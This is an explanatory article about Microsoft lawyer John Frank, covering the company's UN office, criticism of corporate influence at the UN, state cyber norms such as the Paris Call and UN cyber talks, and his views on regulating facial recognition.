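# John Frank of Microsoft on the United Nations, cyber norms and AI governance

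## Who is John Frank, and why did Microsoft open an office at the United Nations?

John Frank is a lawyer who worked for Microsoft from 1994 to 2022 and set up the company's office to the United Nations (UN) in New York in 2020. Many companies send people to the UN's annual gathering each September, but Microsoft's office would keep staff there year-round, and Frank spent much of 2020 explaining why a software company would want that.

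### Career

Frank earned a degree in public and international affairs from Princeton in 1981 and graduated from Columbia Law School in 1985, according to Constellation Research's biography, *John Frank*. He practised at the law firms Skadden and Orrick before Microsoft hired him in Paris in September 1994. There he worked on competition law, software licensing and internet regulation, according to the United Nations' speaker biography, also titled *John Frank*. From 1996 to 2002 he ran Microsoft's legal department for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

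He then worked until 2015 at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, as deputy general counsel and chief of staff to Brad Smith, who later became Microsoft's president. According to the UN Foundation's *John Frank*, his responsibilities there included the law enforcement and national security team, the digital crimes unit and compliance with privacy and competition law. So he came to the UN from two decades of dealing with governments over data, policing and markets, rather than from diplomacy or development work.

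In November 2015, Frank went to Brussels to lead Microsoft's government affairs (lobbying) team for the European Union (EU). While there, he worked with the French government on the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on security in cyberspace. He took over the new UN office on 1 March 2020 and left two years later for the DNA-sequencing company Illumina, where he was to start as chief public affairs officer on 18 April (Illumina, 2022). By June, Microsoft had replaced him with Chris Sharrock, a former British civil servant, as Ainsworth reported in *Who's who in #globaldev* (2022). Sharrock still held the job in May 2025 and had a team in New York, Geneva and Paris, according to *Mr. Chris Sharrock* (2025), a biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

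Frank's current position is unconfirmed. *John Frank*, an undated profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as working at Illumina. But in July 2026 Illumina announced that a new chief legal officer would lead its government affairs teams, which Frank oversaw when he joined. He may have left, or the company may only have changed its reporting lines.

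Microsoft's websites wrongly give Frank's title as "Vice President for UN Affairs" on posts he wrote years before the UN office existed. The title appears on Microsoft's main policy blog on posts from April 2014 and October 2015, when he was still in Redmond. Microsoft's EU policy blog also uses it on most of his Brussels posts, including one on artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2018 and one on facial recognition from September 2019. Only two jointly written posts there give his correct title, Vice President for EU Government Affairs. He wrote the Brussels posts as Microsoft's lobbyist to the EU, so although they are good evidence of what he thought, they are poor evidence of what he wanted from the UN.

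### How the UN works, in brief

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Most of its resolutions are non-binding recommendations. Its yearly session opens in September, followed soon after by "high-level week", when presidents and prime ministers come to speak.

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the secretariat, and can make proposals to states and try to persuade them, but cannot make law for them. António Guterres held the post throughout Frank's time in New York. He is stepping down after a decade (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), and his successor takes office on 1 January 2027.

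Frank used the terms *multilateral* and *multistakeholder* throughout his comments on the UN. In a multilateral process only governments negotiate and decide, while in a multistakeholder process companies, civil society groups and academics also take part. Taking part can mean speaking at a hearing, running a joint project or voting on a board, and much of the disagreement over Frank's case arises because people have different meanings in mind.

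### The New York office

Microsoft (2020) announced the office on 17 January 2020 and named the Danish diplomat Casper Klynge to Frank's old job in Brussels. Both men would report to Brad Smith. Frank's task was to build partnerships with UN agencies, get to know the UN's diplomats and officials, argue for the UN's priorities inside Microsoft and help other Microsoft teams in their dealings with the organisation. The company said openly that those dealings covered "policy and business issues", so the office had a commercial side from the start.

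Frank started in March 2020, just as the pandemic was closing New York, and most of that September's meetings took place online. He introduced the team publicly on 17 September in *Our interconnected world requires collective action*, a post on Microsoft's blog, where he admitted he had met "a few puzzled expressions". He named seven colleagues, some in Seattle and two in Geneva. Microsoft already had people working with the UN in Geneva, but its New York presence was new.

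Frank believed the UN office was the first of its kind. In October 2020, he told an interviewer from Microsoft's own news site that he knew of no other company with one. His later biographies describe him only as the creator of *Microsoft's* first such office.

In the September post he listed seven priorities for the General Assembly session then opening:

1. human rights
2. environmental sustainability
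3. defending democracy and "cyberpeace", including clear rules for states in cyberspace
4. decent work and economic growth, with the aim of helping 25 million people gain digital skills
5. quality education, chiefly through remote learning
6. broadband, with the aim of bringing internet access to 40 million people in Africa, Latin America and Asia by 2022
7. digital tools for UN organisations themselves

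AI is not among them, which is a little surprising, since Frank had written about regulating AI in Brussels and AI ethics had been part of his work there. The closest the post comes is a promise to help UN agencies do more with "computer and data science", which concerns how the UN could use the technology rather than how anyone should govern it. Frank gave no reason for the omission.

The list also varied during 2020. In January the company had picked out four of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN member states set for 2030: education, work and growth, climate, and peace and strong institutions. In an interview with the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) later that year, Frank named six areas and left out digital tools for the UN.

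### His argument for taking part

Frank gave his reasons in the September post and in the two interviews. Neither interviewer pressed him hard. One worked for Microsoft, and the other interviewed him for USCIB, a business association on whose board Frank sat, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr John Frank*.

He began with pandemics, climate change, cyberattacks and terrorist material online, problems that no single government, company or charity can solve. He wrote that, in Microsoft's experience, progress on them requires both cooperation among governments and initiatives that include civil society and business. He told USCIB that multilateral cooperation was "essential" and presented these broader initiatives as an addition to diplomacy, not a replacement for it.

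Frank told Microsoft's interviewer that businesses should come to the UN "not just to talk about policy, but to work on projects together." He said a company like Microsoft had the staff and operational support to carry out a project, and could bring in other companies. His models were the Paris Call and the Christchurch Call, a 2019 pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. They are slightly awkward models for his purpose because France launched the first, and New Zealand and France launched the second. Both show that states and companies can sign up to the same text, but they offer little evidence of what the UN adds.

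Frank's answer was access to governments. Projects need the support of national governments, and in New York a company can meet all of them, "countries big and small, young and old". People who work on the UN usually call this its convening power, meaning that it can bring parties together but cannot command them. Frank did not use the phrase in these texts (the one "convener" he mentioned was USCIB), but he described the same thing from the point of view of someone who wanted to take part. He thought his work in Brussels had prepared him for this, because there too he had dealt with a central institution and its member governments at once. He also thought Microsoft should stay in New York after high-level week, since the officials and negotiations remain there.

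The starting point of Frank's argument is hard to dispute for broadband or cybersecurity. Private companies build and run much of the equipment, and governments that leave them out will be short of both knowledge and means. It is less persuasive where the main obstacle is disagreement among states, as it often is on human rights. The argument also leaves largely open how companies should participate. A company could accept all of it and still only answer questions and deliver equipment when a government asked.

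### The call for reform

Frank wanted a place in the existing system, but he also wanted it to change. In the September post he wrote that a series of crises had exposed how fragile the world's governing institutions were, and that governments, companies and civil society should work towards consensus on how to reform and strengthen them. He repeated the point to USCIB in nearly the same words, calling the moment an "inflection point".

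He did not say which institutions should change, and he proposed no new voting rule, budget or treaty. In both places he said that the reforms still had to be worked out and agreed. He was most concrete elsewhere in the USCIB interview, where he said he wanted a better system of international cooperation on public health, with private companies "deeply engaged" in designing it. He also welcomed the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a technology envoy, which was part of the June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation.

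Frank did say that global governance should become more "inclusive" as well as more effective. Given how he used that word in the rest of the interview, he probably meant that companies and civil society groups should have a larger role. If so, his reform would largely extend his case for the office, and it faces the same objection.

### The objection: participation buys influence

Critics of the UN's ties with business had made their case before Frank arrived. Harris Gleckman, who once ran the New York office of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gave one of the more detailed versions in *They Call it Multistakeholderism. Where Does That Leave the UN?* (2019). He described how companies gain influence. The UN's regular budget had been flat or falling for more than thirty years. Officials short of money look for corporate donors, and they join mixed bodies with companies without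 asking the governments that are supposed to oversee them. Companies can then say that they work with the UN, and they can steer officials towards solutions that suit business. Scientists, women's organisations and other civil society groups lose influence.

In a later essay for Democracy Without Borders, *The UN's stakeholder approach is dangerous for democracy*, Gleckman also questioned the legitimacy of multistakeholder groups. He argued that the founders choose the other key members, so nobody has elected them, and that corporate members usually have disproportionate power from the start.

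Some of the criticism was about Microsoft in particular. In 2017 the company gave the UN's human rights office a $5 million grant as part of a five-year partnership. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, wrote to the office that October to object. Its *Concerns regarding OHCHR partnership with Microsoft* cites the "actual or perceived influence" of corporations on the office's independence. Three years later, Frank described Microsoft's partnership with the office as important.

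In March 2021, while Frank was in his post, civil society groups sent Guterres an open letter opposing a planned high-level body on digital policy that would depend on private funding. More than 170 groups joined the letter, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*. They expected the large technology companies to dominate any such body.

Frank did not reply to these critics in his 2020 interviews, but two of his remarks bear on their criticism. When Microsoft's interviewer asked whether the company was a partner to the UN, he said that it aspired to be, and added, "We're not a government; we don't pretend to be." He also said that Microsoft was not invited to some things. These remarks describe the company's formal position fairly, and they address the concern that companies are taking the seats of states. They do not address Gleckman's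 complaint, which is that companies can gain influence without a seat, through money, expertise and regular contact with officials, and a year-round office for building relationships is a good way to gain it.

Frank made the other remark in September 2021, when he told an online panel that business had a stake in a more successful UN. Microsoft's *Climate change, the digital divide and public health*, a write-up of that month's events, quotes him as saying of such success: "And that's good for us. That's good for the world." He deserves credit for putting the company's interest first and stating it plainly, but he assumed that the two goods go together. They often do, as when a relief agency reaches more people with better software. They can conflict when a UN agency has to choose between suppliers, or when states discuss rules that would bind technology companies. Both situations applied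 to Microsoft, which wanted to equip UN organisations and to be heard on digital policy. Its role as a supplier has grown since Frank left. It has pledged AI and digital infrastructure for the UN's current reform programme, and Digital Watch's *How Microsoft is shaping UN reform through digital infrastructure* treats this as a sign of the UN's growing reliance on Big Tech.

The critics' evidence has limits too. Gleckman gives examples of authority moving towards mixed bodies, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, but he does not trace any particular UN decision to a company's money. ESCR-Net's phrase "actual or perceived" describes only a risk. Some academic work is more favourable to Frank's side. In *Bridging business and human rights and business for peace*, McDonald (2024) used Microsoft's diplomacy as a case study and argued that multinational companies can help with problems that no single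 authority governs. A strictly multilateral UN would also exclude Microsoft's critics as well as Microsoft, and Gleckman concedes that some governments reject "stakeholder" language because they want fewer outsiders of any kind at their meetings.

The two men may largely agree on who should hold formal power. Gleckman approves of the UN conferences of the 1990s, where businesses spoke alongside scientists, farmers and trade unions, but governments alone led the decisions. Nothing Frank said in 2020 rules out that arrangement, though he never said what limits he would put on the role of business. His former colleague Neno Malisevic has stated a limit on Microsoft's behalf, saying that multistakeholder diplomacy "has never been about taking decision-making power away from states."

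Concerns about money and access are harder to answer. Gleckman proposes, among other remedies, clearly defining conflict of interest for UN officials who work with a particular company and having governments review what multistakeholder groups plan to do. Frank could have supported both without giving up any part of his argument for the office, but he didn't propose either of them, or any similar safeguard, in his 2020 post and interviews.

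## What rules did he want for states in cyberspace?

Frank wanted governments to stop harming civilians through cyberspace, and he promoted the non-binding Paris Call. Microsoft had started with a much more ambitious proposal, asking the world's governments in 2017 for a treaty. Frank's later answer about whether the UN should negotiate one is easiest to understand with that proposal in mind.

### The Digital Geneva Convention

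Brad Smith proposed the treaty in February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a meeting of the security industry in San Francisco. His text, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), starts from a gap in the law. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, but states had begun to hack civilians in peacetime, as North Korea did in 2014 when it attacked Sony over a film. Under Smith's convention, governments would:

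- refrain from cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure, and from hacking to steal intellectual property
- help companies to detect, contain and recover from attacks
- report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them

An independent body of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was behind them. Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Technology companies would promise to defend customers everywhere and not to help attack anyone, a stance he called a "Digital Switzerland".

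Two months later the G7 countries published a declaration on cyber norms, which are voluntary rules on what states should and should not do in cyberspace. Smith (2017) welcomed it but wrote that he wanted a legally binding framework because the norms were only voluntary. He added that governments should not use such a framework to bring in new limits on online content.

Frank took up the theme in Brussels ten days after Smith's speech, in a post on Microsoft's EU policy blog titled "Why we need new rules to deal with cyber (in)security". A year later he told the German broadcaster DW (2018), "We are the battlefield." This summed up Smith's argument that companies own most of the cables, data centres and laptops that states attack, so their staff are the first to respond.

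Security specialists quoted by SecurityWeek doubted that a treaty could work, because it would need sanctions for states that broke it and proof of guilt that all parties accepted. They thought both would be very hard to get. Smith's expert body was meant to provide that proof, but he did not explain what would happen to a government that ignored its findings. *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace*, a Microsoft policy paper, cited the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as imperfect agreements that had still done good. The comparison is limited because inspectors can count warheads and chemical stocks, while a government can easily copy and hide malicious code.

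By the end of 2017 Microsoft was describing the treaty as a distant goal. In *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention*, Kaja Ciglic (2017), who directed its policy on government cybersecurity, wrote that states should first make the existing norms more specific, then add a few new ones, then follow them and hold each other to account. A binding agreement would come only after that, and she wrote that most experts expected it to take decades. Smith's February post had given no such timetable. After his post, UN talks among a small group of governmental experts had broken down, and Ciglic called the result a "dead end".

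### The turn to the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018. Meyer (2018) writes in *What Is the 'Paris Call?'* that the French government organised it after years of failed international talks, and that the digital rights group Access Now helped to draft it.

Frank's part in the Call is harder to establish. Constellation Research's biography credits him with working with the French government and the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference, "to propose and launch" it. People usually supply their own professional biographies, and no independent account confirms the claim. Neither Meyer's article nor Smith's launch-day post mentions Frank. The claim is still plausible, because Frank ran Microsoft's Brussels office and the company knew the French officials concerned. Smith debated his treaty proposal with David Martinon, France's ambassador for digital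 affairs, at a Brussels event described in Microsoft's *A new battleground*. Even if the claim is true, "propose" could mean anything from having the idea to commenting on a draft.

The signatories affirm that international law applies in cyberspace, condemn malicious cyber activity in peacetime and agree to work together on nine principles:

1. preventing and recovering from attacks that do serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure
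2. protecting the "public core" of the internet, meaning the shared systems that keep it running, such as the one that matches website names to addresses
3. defending elections against foreign interference by cyber means
4. preventing the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage
5. stopping the spread of malicious software and techniques
6. making digital products secure throughout their life and supply chain
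7. improving "cyber hygiene", or basic security habits
8. preventing companies and other private actors from "hacking back" at their attackers
9. promoting international norms and measures that build confidence between states

The Call keeps much of Smith's list, including the protection of infrastructure and intellectual property. It drops his investigating body and replaces the duty to report software flaws with a general encouragement to disclose them responsibly. Its wording is also weaker. Smith wanted governments to commit to *avoiding* attacks, whereas the Call's signatories express willingness to cooperate in *preventing* them. A state could sign without explicitly promising not to attack other countries' hospitals and power grids.

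Smith did not mention the treaty in his launch-day post for Microsoft, *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world*. He called the Call "a stronger foundation for progress ahead", which suggests he saw it as a first stage rather than a substitute for the treaty. New America's *Five Things You Need to Know About France's New Cyber Norm Proposal* (2018) describes the Call's substance as "not particularly original" and notes that some people saw it as a symbolic step towards Smith's convention. The range of signatories was new. The 370 founding supporters included 51 governments, over 200 companies and business associations and almost 100 non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

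### Frank's case for signing

Frank, still Microsoft's EU lobbyist, reviewed the Call's first year in *Paris Call: Growing Consensus on Cyberspace*, a post on the company's policy blog on 12 November 2019. He reported that the number of supporters had nearly tripled to more than 1,000, including 74 states, more than 350 international, civil society and public-sector organisations, and more than 600 private companies.

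Frank counted 42 European states, 13 from Asia and the Pacific, ten from Latin America, eight from Africa, and Canada, which makes 74. He accurately described this as "almost 40 percent" of the UN's members, since 74 of 193 is 38%. But more than half of the governments were European, and few were African. Only a few more states joined after that first year. Frank gave the number as 78 in his 2020 interview with USCIB, and it was about 80 by November 2021, according to Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms*.

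The United States, Frank's own country, was the most notable absentee from the Call. More than 130 American signatories had joined, including the states of Colorado, Virginia and Washington and the cities of San Jose and Louisville. Some did so after ransomware attacks on local governments. Frank thought this strengthened the case for the federal government to join. He argued that it had already endorsed the norms behind the Call and should find the "one new commitment", the protection of elections, easy to accept.

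This was a shrewd argument, since the US position was that existing law already covered cyberspace and new conventions were unnecessary. If the Call mostly restated old commitments, the US could sign it without taking on many new ones. But the Call contained more new material than he said. *Advancing International Cyber Norms*, a compendium Microsoft helped to edit, notes that norms to protect the internet's public core had also been proposed only recently, mainly by an independent commission.

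The United States did join in November 2021, when Vice President Kamala Harris visited Paris. By then Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president, and there is no sign that Frank's argument led to the decision.

### The work on elections

Frank wanted signatories to carry out projects as well as endorse principles. His main example was a group that Microsoft founded with the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. It was meant to collect good practice and help governments and others defend themselves against election interference.

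The group, with Canada's government as a third partner, produced a guide to countering election interference. One finding was that a country's intelligence services and election officials may hardly know each other, which leaves a gap for attackers. Another was that a series of small acts, such as a leak followed by a false story, can add up to serious interference even if no single act is serious on its own. The guide is useful to an election commission, but it doesn't restrain a state that wants to interfere, and Frank didn't claim it would.

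The work also overlapped with Microsoft's business. In May 2019, before the European Parliament elections, Frank announced in *Taking further steps to support electoral integrity in Europe* (2019) that the company was extending AccountGuard, a service that warns political campaigns of attacks, to eight more European countries. The service came at no extra cost, but campaigns had to use Office 365, Microsoft's paid software. The company's free security training did not require Office 365. Frank called the training "technology neutral", and close to 1,000 people had taken it.

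### Do the signatures show a consensus?

In the November 2019 post Frank called the support for the Call a "widespread, global, multi-stakeholder consensus about acceptable behavior in cyberspace". "Multi-stakeholder" is fair, because no earlier agreement on cybersecurity had brought together so many governments, companies and civil society groups, but "global" is wrong because the United States, China, Russia and India had not joined when he wrote. Their absence greatly weakens an agreement on how states should behave in cyberspace, since they are the states most able to violate it.

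The Call also has no means of checking what its signatories do. *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, a German Marshall Fund paper from early 2021, acknowledges that compliance is voluntary and that nobody monitors it. The admission carries some weight because GMF produced the paper in partnership with Microsoft.

The paper also contains the best defence of the Call. Enforcement would be difficult technically and politically, so a version with penalties would probably have attracted few governments. The Call can still help countries put norms into practice, and it gives companies and civil society somewhere to develop ideas for the UN's talks. On this view, norms slowly change what governments regard as normal. GMF suggested setting up a liaison office that might eventually assess whether signatories kept their commitments.

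That is a reasonable defence of the Call as a forum, but it doesn't support Frank's claim about consensus. Better evidence for that claim came from the UN in 2015, when experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of state behaviour. The Call builds on those norms, so the great powers had accepted many of its principles before France restated them. Ciglic complained that the 2015 wording was so general that states could go on violating the norms without consequence, and more signatures on another general text could not fix that.

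### Would he have supported a binding UN treaty?

In 2020, Russia, China and others were pressing for a binding UN instrument on cybersecurity. In the USCIB interview that year, the interviewer asked Frank how business could build support for "our view" that such an instrument risked doing more harm than good.

Frank neither adopted that view nor defended a treaty. He answered that the clearest message from the UN's talks was that countries wanted to build their own capacity, both to protect themselves and to understand the norms. He listed several voluntary initiatives, including the Paris Call. He said more countries had to become able to take part fully, and everyone had to make the agreed principles specific enough to apply, before it would be time to "evaluate how to approach new legal instruments."

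This sequence is close to Ciglic's from 2017, but it puts building capacity first and ends differently. Smith's aim was a treaty, and Ciglic's sequence ended with one. Frank promised only to "evaluate how to approach" legal instruments, which could equally mean drafting one or working out how to resist one.

The setting may explain some of his caution. He was speaking to a business association that opposed a treaty, and he sat on its board. Russia and China led the treaty under discussion, and companies feared it would become a tool for controlling content. Smith had always insisted that binding rules must not be used that way, so someone could support his convention and oppose this treaty without contradiction. Frank didn't draw this distinction in the interview, though it would have answered the question more directly.

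There are good reasons for his order of work. A government with no cyber specialists cannot negotiate a treaty properly or tell whether others are keeping it. Vague rules also make poor law. Participants in the Paris Call's 2021 workshops found the existing norms "fuzzy" and noted that governments had no universal definition of critical infrastructure, which they had agreed not to attack. UN experts did make progress that year by naming sectors such as health care, energy and water.

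Frank gave no test for when the first two stages would be complete, so a government that benefits from vague rules could always ask for more discussion and training. Ciglic had warned that "waiting emboldens the status quo". Smith at least made a definite demand of governments, even if few were likely to meet it.

### Who gets into the UN's cyber talks?

The UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was the forum where all member states could discuss behaviour in cyberspace. Only states negotiated there, so the USCIB interviewer was wrong to call it "a multi-stakeholder group". The first OEWG, which the General Assembly created in 2018, did have a mandate to consult companies, NGOs and academics, and Microsoft contributed.

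The first group finished in March 2021 and a second ran until 2025. Frank represented Microsoft at the UN for part of this time, but colleagues in its digital diplomacy team wrote the company's main posts on the talks, so the posts don't necessarily express his views. According to Microsoft's list of UN posts, Kate O'Sullivan wrote "UN makes critical progress on cybersecurity" in March 2021, and Ciglic wrote a post that August on the next stage of UN cyber diplomacy.

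States also disputed who could attend the second group's formal sessions. Under rules they settled in 2022, NGOs with official consultative status at the UN could attend. Everyone else, including companies, could attend only if no state objected, so a single government could keep out a critic or a rival country's company. That summer, Russia objected to more than twenty organisations, and Ukraine objected to several Russian ones.

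In October 2020, 40 countries backed a French-led plan to replace the two parallel sets of talks then running with a more flexible UN programme, while Russia proposed renewing the OEWG. States reached a compromise in July 2025, when the second OEWG adopted its final report by consensus and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a "permanent, open and inclusive forum for State-led discussions".

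The mechanism is accurately described as "state-led". It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. Outsiders had a dialogue session on the third day, and some had already spoken to her online, including the Association for Progressive Communications (2026), an NGO network, which gave a statement on 17 July. But states can still object to an organisation's accreditation, and have objected to several, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Canada, Norway and Italy were among those who raised the problem in July. Defenders of the objections replied that they are allowed under the agreed rules and keep the talks from becoming politicised.

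The mechanism's agenda is closer to what Frank wanted than its rules of access are. One of its two specialist groups deals with threats to critical infrastructure. The other deals with the basic capacities countries need to protect that infrastructure and apply the agreed norms, which is where he wanted to start. López also announced a pool of experts to support these groups, which may allow some outsiders to take part.

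### The cybercrime convention

The UN has meanwhile produced a binding treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia initiated. It deals with catching criminals and sharing electronic evidence across borders, so it would not regulate state attacks of the kind Smith had in mind. The Paris Call's signatories had already endorsed an older treaty, the Budapest Convention, as a key tool against cybercrime.

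The General Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Activists and technology companies objected that governments could use it to abuse human rights, as RTB News reported in *UN Cybercrime Treaty to be Signed in Hanoi to Tackle Global Offences* (2025). By December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

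The treaty gives some support to both sides of the 2020 argument. Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities" but got one about hacking and fraud, according to the title of Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. So the state that starts a UN treaty does not necessarily control what goes into it. But Russia and China are already trying to widen this one through a supplementary protocol, which states will discuss in January 2027. According to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), China's proposal would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and Russia's covers extremism and "historical content". The EU and Britain want evidence of a gap in the law before states add any new crimes, which is similar to Frank's preference for doing the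 groundwork first.

States have also not settled who may attend the convention's future meetings. In January 2026, negotiators failed to agree on the rules for NGOs and other outsiders. They were still divided in November over how long accreditation should last, when outsiders may speak and whether they may criticise countries by name.

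## What did he say about governing AI, and what did the UN do after he left?

Frank made his clearest remarks on governing AI during his time in Brussels. They were only about facial recognition, which he wanted regulated by binding law. AI does not come up in his 2020 interviews in New York, although the UN announced a plan for an AI advisory body three months after he started there. The body began work 18 months after he left.

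### Binding rules for facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored images to confirm who someone is or to pick a person out of a crowd. Microsoft sold it, and in December 2018 Brad Smith asked governments to regulate it. Microsoft also adopted principles for its own work, including fairness, transparency and "lawful surveillance".

Frank was already speaking about AI in Brussels. In September 2018 he published "AI and us: time to frame the conversation" on Microsoft's EU policy blog. In February 2019 he gave the opening address at an exhibition of AI projects in Helsinki, according to the conference programme of the Council of Europe (2019), a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

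Frank set out his views most fully in *The stakes are too high to let facial recognition regulation slide* (2019), an op-ed for the German site FOCUS Online that Microsoft republished in English that September. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had promised a law on AI within her first hundred days. Frank wrote that high-level principles "aren't enough" and that "we need binding regulation – and we need it now." This went further than Microsoft's position in June, when its *Sharing the benefits of AI-driven growth* (2019) only encouraged the EU to "consider developing appropriate regulations".

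Frank said the technology should be regulated because it was in its infancy, which some people saw as a reason to wait. Without a legal minimum, he said, there would be a "race to the bottom". The argument is sound. It also suited Microsoft, which had already accepted some limits on itself, because a law would impose similar limits on less careful rivals.

He was much more cautious about rules for states in cyberspace, where he wanted to build capacity first and consider legal instruments later. The difference is reasonable, because the EU can fine companies that break its laws, but nobody can do the same to a government that hacks a hospital.

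Frank named three concerns: privacy, bias and democratic freedoms. On privacy, he thought the EU's data protection law, which already covered biometric data, was a good foundation. On bias, he noted that researchers had found higher error rates for women and racial minorities, and he blamed inaccurate or unrepresentative training data. He wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what their systems could and could not do, and he wanted independent testers to check the systems for accuracy and bias. If the technology ever became reliable enough for decisions about policing, parole, jobs or mortgages, he wanted a human to review those decisions.

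He proposed less to protect democratic freedoms. He warned that someone could use the technology to follow "anyone, anywhere and without any oversight", but he proposed no specific rule against this and only asked politicians to think carefully about "how, where and whether" to use the technology. His measures against bias would not prevent such tracking and could even make it easier, since a system that makes fewer mistakes about minorities is also better at tracking everyone.

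### Regulation or a ban?

Frank returned to the subject on 15 January 2020, two days before Microsoft announced his UN job. He was the guest on Lilkov's *The European society at a technological juncture with John Frank, Microsoft* (2020), a podcast episode from the Martens Centre, the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party. According to Microsoft's summary, he called ethics an essential foundation and said "society is not going to accept technology that doesn't reflect our social values." He acknowledged the risks of bias and mass surveillance, but thought Europe should consider uses of facial recognition case by case instead of banning them all.

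His claim about society is doubtful as a prediction. Frank himself had written in the op-ed that people rarely question AI services because the services make life easier. ITPro's *Microsoft disagrees with EU facial-recognition ban* reports that British police used facial recognition despite failure rates as high as 98%, and that members of parliament called for a halt to the trials. The claim works better as a statement of what society *should* accept, but then somebody has to decide which values count and enforce them.

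In April 2019, Khari Johnson argued in VentureBeat for a moratorium on facial recognition, in a passage that Mind Matters (2020) later quoted. He found it hard to see how Microsoft could insist that the technology be fair but oppose a moratorium that would make fairness a condition of using it. He also accused the company of defending human rights in California while being complicit in violations in China.

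Johnson's first point applies to Frank's proposals too. Frank wanted independent testing, but he did not say that a system had to pass before police or shops could use it. If they use it before then, its errors harm the people it wrongly identifies. A moratorium would require the developer to show that the system was fair before selling it.

A coalition in Germany went further and called for a ban on automated facial recognition, according to a press release from FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. The best argument for a ban is that even a camera network that recognises everybody correctly ends anonymity in public, a problem that testing cannot solve.

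The best argument against a general ban is that facial recognition has many uses. *Facial recognition*, by Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber, first lists unlocking a smartphone, which threatens nobody. Frank was right to reject a ban on every use, but EU officials were considering a much narrower one. In the week of the podcast, a leaked draft of a Commission policy paper raised the idea of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years while officials worked out how to control the risks.

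Smith opposed that idea, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was open to it. Google had refused to sell its facial recognition technology, according to TechHQ's *Microsoft, Google clash on proposed EU facial recognition ban*, so a pause would probably have hurt its business less than Microsoft's. The Commission left the ban out of the final paper in February 2020.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the United States had a national law governing it. This partial moratorium was close to what Johnson had asked for, but it covered only one group of customers.

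The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines bans with case-by-case rules. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also forbids anyone to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It classes most other systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk. Their developers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight, which take effect later than the bans.

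Much of this resembles Frank's 2019 list. The main difference is in live police use, which the EU banned with exceptions. Frank seems to have wanted to allow the technology with conditions, although his word "whether" left room for banning some uses.

### The risks he did not discuss

In the op-ed, the podcast summary and his 2020 interviews, Frank did not discuss loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. He also did not discuss catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon. This is not very surprising for 2019. His examples of everyday AI were navigation systems that avoid traffic jams and streaming services that suggest films.

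Some of his reasoning would also apply to those risks. He argued for early rules because "the ship will have sailed" by the time the first dystopian uses appear, and that argument is even stronger for irreversible harms. His remedies are harder to apply, because testing a general-purpose system for everything it might do or help someone do is much more difficult than measuring how often a facial recognition system misidentifies a face.

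### The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

In the same month as Frank's op-ed, Microsoft gave the UN a more cautious message about AI. A panel that Guterres had set up in 2018 had recommended audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards. Microsoft (2019) replied that these would be helpful but that "locking in such mechanisms may be premature" at that stage of the technology. It wanted discussion of good practice and the harder problems of governance, and recommended joining work coordinated by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

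The company's reason for waiting, that the technology was still developing, is one Frank rejected in his op-ed. His name is not on the reply, however, and the reply does not strictly contradict him, because he wanted tests for one application and the panel wanted schemes for AI in general.

Guterres built on the panel's work in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which he issued on 11 June 2020, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* page. AI was one of the roadmap's eight areas for action. He wanted to help countries build the capacity to develop and use AI, and to address "the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions", according to the United Nations' summary *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*. That second aim fits poorly with Microsoft's preference for the OECD, since most developing countries are not members.

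His main proposal on AI was a multistakeholder advisory body. Its members would come from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, according to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*. They would advise the Secretary-General and the wider world on trustworthy AI, share good practice and exchange views on technical standards and compliance. The body would have no power to make rules.

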